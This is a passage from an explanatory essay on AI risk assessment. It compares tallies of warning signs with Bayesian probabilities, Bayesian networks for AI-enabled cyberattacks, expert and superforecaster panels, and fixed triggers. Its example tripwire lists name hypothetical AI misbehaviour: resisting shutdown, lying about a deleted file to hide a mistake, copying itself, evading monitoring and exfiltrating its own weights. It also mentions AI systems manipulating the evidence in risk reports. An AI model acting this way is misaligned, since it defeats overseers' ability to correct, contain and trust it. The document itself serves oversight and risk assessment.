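In 1967, the CIA began studying ways to avoid such inconsistencies. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by the former CIA analyst Zlotnick, describes a method in which analysts chose a starting probability and then estimated only the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, while a computer updated the odds. Zlotnick cites research suggesting that people judge single pieces of evidence better than they sum up a large body of it.

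Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, reports a trial from September 1969, when some intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China within a month. Six senior analysts from different CIA offices initially put the probability of an attack at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Every week they gave a new probability by intuition and listed the events that had influenced them. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated how likely each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. The events could include things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet army reserves.

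The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability stayed below the intuitive one throughout the month, so it was closer to the truth. But this is weak evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowered people's estimates would have looked good that month. For the sixth analyst, who had started at 85%, the calculated probability was even higher than the intuitive one.

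The trial was more successful at explaining disagreements. Before it began, analysts had accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody had a record of who had considered what. Unlike a count of warning signs, the trial let anyone see that one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign that there would be no war.

The CIA later used the method in regular reports. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes three series on possible wars in Vietnam, between the Soviet Union and China, and in the Middle East. In one example, Israel's finance minister says that the country's economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst judges that the minister would be 99% likely to say this if Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days and 80% likely if it isn't. The statement raises the probability of an attack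 only from 10% to 12%, but a checklist with the item "minister speaks of war" would count it as a full hit.

The reports also had rules for several problems that additive scores tend to ignore:

- If two items seemed to overlap, an analyst rated only one of them.
- When little had happened, the coordinator could add an item asking how likely it was that *only* these events would occur if an attack were coming.
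- The probabilities used evidence from a fixed period, so old items eventually dropped out.

None of the wars the analysts were asked about broke out during the periods they studied. Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did, which fits Karvetski and Mandel's finding that people change their minds too little. But without a war, the CIA couldn't learn whether the method would have warned of one.

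Some problems remained. Zlotnick points out that President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba were more likely if missiles were on their way, so an analyst who applied the rule mechanically would have raised the probability of missiles, even though Kennedy meant the warnings to prevent them. It was also hard to treat pieces of evidence as independent. Once a country has threatened its neighbour for weeks, the only plausible alternative to a coming invasion may be that it is applying extreme pressure without meaning to invade. Troop movements are almost as likely in that case, so they hardly change the odds.

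The method never replaced ordinary analysis. Schweitzer saw it as a supplement that suited only questions with distinct outcomes and a steady flow of evidence. The reports were at least three days old when readers received them, which was too slow for a crisis. A few analysts also chose their ratings to get the result they wanted, until the organisers stopped putting names on the calculated lines.

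Numbers were unpopular for other reasons. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a related experiment at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which began putting percentages in some of its reports in 1976. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the change. But the officials who had pushed for it soon left, and some analysts worried that percentages made a hunch look too precise. A study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little demand for numbers. The same attitudes may have limited use of the CIA's Bayesian reports, but they are not evidence that either method was inaccurate.

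### How accurate real forecasts have been

One Defense Intelligence Agency analyst told Marchio that the percentages had suffered because nobody consistently tracked whether the judgements came true. Without that record, the agency couldn't check whether the percentages were calibrated. The unit that Mandel and Barnes studied kept numerical forecasts, which distinguished well between events that happened and those that didn't, but were too close to 50%. Participants in the graffiti experiment were too cautious in the same way, although they were not analysts and their task was artificial.

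Combining forecasts has also worked on real questions. In 2010, the US intelligence community launched an experimental prediction market, in which analysts trade on the outcomes of events and the price serves as a shared probability. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which found that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those from conventional analysis of the same questions. This is better evidence for combining judgements than the tribe experiment, because the questions were real and had known outcomes.

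Real forecasts were very good, but the analysts in the tribe experiment did little better than chance. Analysts who forecast real events can use years of knowledge about a country, which was no help with fictional tribes. Some real questions may also be easier because, as Zlotnick notes, next week's situation is usually much like today's, so an analyst who always predicts no change will often be right. A good overall record therefore doesn't show whether analysts would foresee a rare and sudden disaster, which is what people who track AI risk most want to know.

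### Comparing tallies with forecasts

None of these experiments concerned AI, and none compared a count of warning signs with probabilities based on the same evidence. Researchers could make that comparison using past AI models that later tests showed to have or lack a particular dangerous ability. Evaluators would see only the evidence available before those tests. Half would fill in a ten-sign checklist, and half would estimate the probability that each model had the ability.

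For a fair comparison, the researchers would first have to convert the checklist totals into probabilities, using results from a separate set of models. They could also list one finding under two headings in some files and leave out a test in others, to see which group handles double counting and missing evidence better.

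## What to use instead of a tally

People who maintain a list of warning signs have at least four better options than adding up the signs. Roughly in order of effort, they can repair the list, model how the harm would happen, ask a panel for forecasts, or write out an argument and let outsiders challenge it. Whichever they choose, they also need a separate rule for deciding what to do about the danger.

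### Repairing the list

Suppose a group keeps a ten-item tripwire list for one AI project and publishes a score of 7/10. To fix this, the group first gives every entry a date and a source, and separates items for which it searched and found nothing from items nobody checked.

| Entry | Original mark | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Passes hacking test A | Hit | Developer's tests, March |
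| 2. Passes hacking test B | Hit | Developer's tests, March |
| 3. Passes a biology exam | Hit | Developer's tests, March |
| 4. Resists shutdown | Hit | Outside laboratory's trial, April |
| 5. Press reports of loss of control | Hit | Articles about the April trial |
| 6. Deceives its operators | Hit | Lied about a deleted file, June |
| 7. Conceals its errors | Hit | The same lie, June |
| 8. Tries to copy itself | Blank | Evaluators looked in May and found nothing |
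| 9. Behaves worse when it seems unwatched | Blank | Evaluators looked in May and found nothing |
| 10. Evades monitoring in real use | Blank | Nobody has looked |

The sources show that entries 4 and 5 come from the same trial and entries 6 and 7 from the same lie, so the group merges each pair. It also merges entries 1 to 3, which are separate tests but mostly reflect general capability. That leaves three hits, two absences and one unknown.

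Next, the group estimates how often its search would find each sign in a dangerous project and in a safe one. These estimates have to allow for weak searches and for models that hide their behaviour.

| Evidence | Dangerous projects | Safe projects | Result | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High general capability | 90% | 40% | Hit | 2.25 |
| Resists shutdown | 60% | 20% | Hit | 3 |
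| Lies to hide a mistake | 50% | 25% | Hit | 2 |
| Tries to copy itself | 30% | 5% | Absence | 0.74 |
| Behaves worse when it seems unwatched | 60% | 15% | Absence | 0.47 |
| Evades monitoring in real use | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested | 1 |

With a base rate of 5%, the calculation is:

1/19 × 2.25 × 3 × 2 × 0.74 × 0.47 = 0.25, or about 20%

| Version of the list | Probability of danger |
| --- | --- |
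| 7/10, read as a percentage | 70% |
| Seven hits and three absences, converted as in the ten-indicator example | 94% |
| The same, with the untested item left out | 97% |
| Entries with a common cause merged (three hits, two absences) | 26% |
| Each remaining entry given its own ratio | 20% |

Nearly all of the fall comes from merging duplicates. Estimating a separate ratio for each entry took the most thought but changed the answer by only six points, so a group with one afternoon should use it to look for duplicates.

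The 20% still depends on guesses. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the combined ratio anywhere from half to twice the group's figure, the probability runs from 2% to 51%. The group should publish that range with the central figure, the base rate and the period it covers. The range is wide, perhaps too wide for some readers, but it reflects what this evidence supports and is narrow enough for some decisions.

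Nobody has tested a repaired list of AI warning signs against outcomes. The CIA's Bayesian reports used several of the same rules, but no war occurred, so their ability to warn of one went untested. Some signs may also still overlap after related ones are merged. For instance, more capable models might be better at resisting shutdown, and a list has no place to record that connection.

### Modelling how the harm would happen

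A *Bayesian network* can represent it. The network is a diagram in which each *node* stands for something uncertain, and arrows run from each node to the ones it influences. Every node has a table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Here is an invented table for the node "serious incident within a year".

| Model is highly capable | Monitoring is weak | Probability of an incident |
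| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.1% |
| No | Yes | 1% |
| Yes | No | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |

If 40% of models are highly capable and 25% have weak monitoring, independently, the network gives an overall incident probability of 2.8%. Suppose also that 90% of highly capable models, and 20% of the others, pass each of two hacking tests. Passing one test raises the probability of an incident to 5.0%, and passing both raises it to 6.1%. Further passes can't raise it above 6.5%, the probability for a model known to be highly capable. If that model also turns out to have weak monitoring, the probability rises to 20%. The network therefore limits how much repeated tests can add and gives extra weight to a dangerous combination, without anyone adjusting the points by hand.

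Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine networks for different kinds of cyberattack. Each multiplies four quantities to estimate the damage per year. Their fullest example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand money. These are their estimates for attackers who get little or no help from AI.

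| Input | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Criminal groups making such attacks | 10 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million |

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, from breaking in (60%) to encrypting the files (80%). The attackers have at least an even chance at every step, averaging 75%, but they fail 94% of the time because they have to succeed at all nine. To avoid double counting, Murray and colleagues left out "evading defences" as a separate step, since an attacker who gets through the other steps has already evaded them.

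People can check what these inputs imply, which they can't do with a count of warning signs. The inputs imply that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible. Scaled up to all ransomware gangs, they imply total ransoms of about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put the real total for 2024 at $813 million.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each input would change if attackers had a model that could complete particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for the ransomware case. Each had to make 50 estimates for that case alone, so the team used an AI model playing five invented experts for all nine networks. With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

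For ransomware, the simulated experts' most likely figure was $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that could do every task on both benchmarks, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

These figures are a demonstration, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to *reduce* the damage, this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks. The networks also leave out any improvement in companies' defences, and AI models have become far better at hacking since 2025. The exercise is good for showing people where they disagree. A critic who disputes the 60% estimate for breaking in can see how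 much difference it makes.

Cybercrime is a favourable case because it leaves records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity experts have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have never occurred. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies may overstate a cyber threat in industry reports to sell protection against it. They still recommend Bayesian networks, partly because engineers have used them for other rare disasters, such as ship collisions and chains of explosions in chemical plants. One test they suggest is to give a network only the data from before a real incident and see whether it predicts the incident.

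Size is also a problem, because a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows that somebody has to fill in. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method, although the European Union's code of practice calls for AI developers to use it.

### Asking a panel

A panel can skip the model and forecast the outcome directly. It needs a precisely defined event, a deadline and a scoring rule that rewards honesty. The usual rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score to expect is:

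q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

The organisers then have to combine the forecasts. Averaging generally helps, as the experiments with analysts found, but for rare events the choice of average matters. If five people say 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the mean is 5.3%, the median is 1%, and averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 1.2%. A panel should choose its method before it sees the forecasts.

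Panels can also find out which warning signs are worth watching. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, developed a method for this called *conditional trees*. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the method on AI risk. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters screened them.

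For each question that survived, forecasters estimated how likely the event was and what they would think about extinction if it happened. From this the team calculated how much of a forecaster's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is:

−p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Uncertainty about an event with probability p is zero when p is 0% or 100% and largest when p is 50%. One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, and would raise the probability of extinction to 10% if that happened. Learning whether AI systems will do this by 2030 would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction from 0.0079 to 0.0059 on average, a 25% reduction.

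The table gives the superforecasters' averages for five possible signs.

| Sign | Chance that it happens | Factor by which it multiplies the probability of extinction | Share of uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
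| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system for seeking power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be practical to make | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

A tally would give each of these signs one point, although the superforecasters considered the top one about 300 times as informative as the bottom one. Because they thought the event was very unlikely, the factor in the third column is nearly equal to a likelihood ratio, so a panel like this could supply the numbers that a repaired list needs.

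The method produced better questions than those already popular on forecasting websites. For questions with answers due by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues found theirs nine times as informative on average. But the ranking within their own list is unreliable. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant, and without the forecaster who gave 25%, the average for the second sign in the table would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%. The screening also worked badly for the experts. They ranked the sign about AI making purchases second among those for 2030, even though the team had picked it at random from the questions that screened poorly.

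Seven of the superforecasters also judged every combination of the four stronger signs, which avoids assuming that the signs are independent. They would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction about elevenfold if all four appeared and cut it to about a third of its original value if none did. The experts would also treat the absence of a sign as evidence, lowering their estimate by about 40% if no developer had shut down a power-seeking system by 2050.

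The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Part of this gap arose because most of the experts were recruited from networks of people already worried about AI. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, the median expert estimate was 3%.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain the rest well, because the superforecasters had already taken part in a long structured debate with worried experts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Track records can't settle the matter either, because superforecasters earned theirs on questions that resolved within a few years and rarely involved anything unprecedented. Some of the estimates were also unstable. The superforecasters' average had risen from 0.25%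 to 0.94% by the time they considered the combinations of signs some months later, mainly because one of them had gone from 1% to 4.2%.

Scoring forecasts could eventually help with the nearer signs. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the four most informative ones to public forecasts. The answers, due in 2030, will show who predicted them better and whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.

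Polling AI models is not a substitute for assembling a panel, though it is much cheaper. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 models. Because the models learned from much of the same human writing, their answers are not independent, and their agreement may only reflect what people have already published.

A panel can also forecast nearer and smaller harms than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Answers like these are more useful to a government planning its budget than a forecast for 2100, and people can check them sooner.

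### Arguing from all the evidence

In a written assessment, the writers can use evidence that doesn't fit into a list, a table or a forecasting question. They describe how the harm could happen, what the tests showed, what the safeguards would stop and what they still don't know, and then defend a conclusion. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the main current example among AI companies.

Outside review makes such a document more than advocacy. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it could reject the evidence in the report and still accept the conclusion on other grounds. A total can't record a verdict like that. For models past its automated-research threshold, Anthropic promises review by at least one outsider who is expert, candid and disinterested. It would prefer a system in which third parties decide whether each developer's argument is good enough, since developers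 may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

Written arguments have their own weaknesses. A company can choose its reviewers and redact what they rely on, and a fluent report can hide a weak inference. Anthropic's policy also anticipates that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence in it. Reviewers would then have to treat much of that evidence as suspect.

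A conclusion like "the risk is low" is also impossible to score afterwards. Authors could fix this by ending each report with a few numerical forecasts, such as a 5% chance that an outside tester finds a way around the new filters within six months. Those forecasts wouldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, but after several reports readers would know whether the authors tend to be too confident.

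### When to act

A probability becomes useful when someone compares it with what a precaution costs. Suppose the precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L if the danger is real. If p is the probability of danger, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, while taking the precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means when:

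p > C ÷ L

If a precaution costs one-fiftieth as much as the loss it would prevent, it is justified once the probability of that loss exceeds 2%. In the ten-indicator example, four hits give a probability of 6%, which is three times that threshold, so the precaution is justified even though a score of 4/10 looks reassuring.

Karnofsky applies the same test to AI safeguards, which he thinks should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides. He counts the benefits people lose while a company delays or restricts a model among those downsides, and warns that this makes the test hard to pass.

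The table applies the rule to three precautions against a loss of $100 million, considering each one alone and assuming that it would work.

| Precaution | Cost | Act above | Hits needed, base rate 5% | Hits needed, base rate 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the model's network access | $100,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 3 |
| Have a person approve every risky action | $2 million | 2% | 4 | 5 |
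| Pause the project | $30 million | 30% | 6 | 7 |

Each precaution has its own threshold for action, so no single score marks the danger point. A precaution that would work only half the time has twice the threshold of an otherwise identical one that would always work.

The rule also shows when a vague estimate is good enough. The repaired list gave about 20%, with a range from 2% to 51%. Even the bottom of that range, 2.3% before rounding, is high enough to justify having a person approve risky actions. The range doesn't settle whether to pause the project, so more evidence would be worth gathering for that decision.

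Disagreement also matters less for some decisions than for others. The experts' 16.8% and the superforecasters' 0.25% are both above 0.1%, so both groups should support any precaution that would reliably prevent extinction and whose downsides they consider a thousandth as bad as extinction. If they considered the downsides a fiftieth as bad, only the experts should support it.

The probability that justifies spending depends heavily on whose losses count. If the company would bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss, it would wait until the probability reached 20% before spending $2 million, even though the threshold for society as a whole is 2%. In their white paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues argue that the people who control AI are mostly not the people who would suffer from an attack, and that what counts as an intolerable risk is a question for society that statistics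 can't answer.

### The case for fixed triggers

All of this assumes that someone will estimate the probability honestly and in time. The good reasons to doubt that are the best argument for fixed triggers, such as AI companies' capability thresholds.

Nobody can check a probability for an event that has never happened, which makes it easy to argue down. Suppose a company wants to avoid a precaution required at 2%, and four hits have given 6%, as in the earlier example. If its staff cut the starting odds and five of the likelihood ratios by a fifth each, the probability falls to 1.7%. Each change would look reasonable alone, and no later event would prove any of them wrong. A company that has promised to act when a model passes a particular test can still quibble about the result, but it has fewer numbers to adjust.

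Good estimates also take a long time to produce. The conditional-trees project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and Murray and colleagues report that a proper expert panel takes weeks or months for a single scenario. That is far too slow once an AI system has started copying itself to other servers.

Karnofsky proposes attaching a *limit eval* to a trigger, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, so that the trigger doesn't become a matter of interpretation. For example, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. If a model passes, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, so the company should assume it has the dangerous ability. Companies can use simpler tests at earlier stages, because a model that fails an easy prerequisite would probably fail the limit eval.

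Some people also defend fixed limits on moral grounds. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI "red lines" to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Under these treaties, some risks are intolerable in themselves, so a government can't justify a stockpile by calculating that an accident is unlikely.

But a trigger alone doesn't show how large the risk is or how much a safeguard reduces it, which is Murray and colleagues' main complaint about the companies' policies. It also does nothing about a danger that stays just below the threshold.

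### A tripwire beside an estimate

The two approaches work better together, provided the tripwire is a sign that safe systems almost never show. Suppose the sign is an AI agent in real use trying to send its own weights to an outside server, and that it appears in 30% of dangerous projects and 0.5% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 60. If 50 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous, the tripwire goes off in 15 dangerous projects and about 5 safe ones. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to 76%.

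With a sign this strong, the company doesn't need to know the exact base rate to justify a response that costs far less than the loss it would avert. If cutting off the agent's network access costs one-fiftieth of that loss, an alarm justifies doing so at any base rate above about 0.03%. The company can apply the cost rule in advance, write down the response as a fixed trigger, and let an engineer on the night shift carry it out without calling a meeting.

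The estimate is still needed because the tripwire misses 35 of the 50 dangerous projects. When it doesn't fire, the probability of danger falls only from 5% to 3.6%. Those 35 projects may show weaker signs, such as rising capability, poor monitoring and small lies to operators. A repaired list or a network can combine these signs into a probability high enough to act on.

After an alarm, the company should immediately cut the agent's access, save the logs and stop similar agents, since these steps can be reversed. It should then update the probability that the project is unsafe before deciding on anything as disruptive as a long pause. In about a quarter of cases, investigators would find a safe project, perhaps one where an engineer had misconfigured a backup. Someone outside the team that wants to ship the product should decide when to restore access and record the reason, so that the next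 estimate of how often safe projects trigger the tripwire can include the case.
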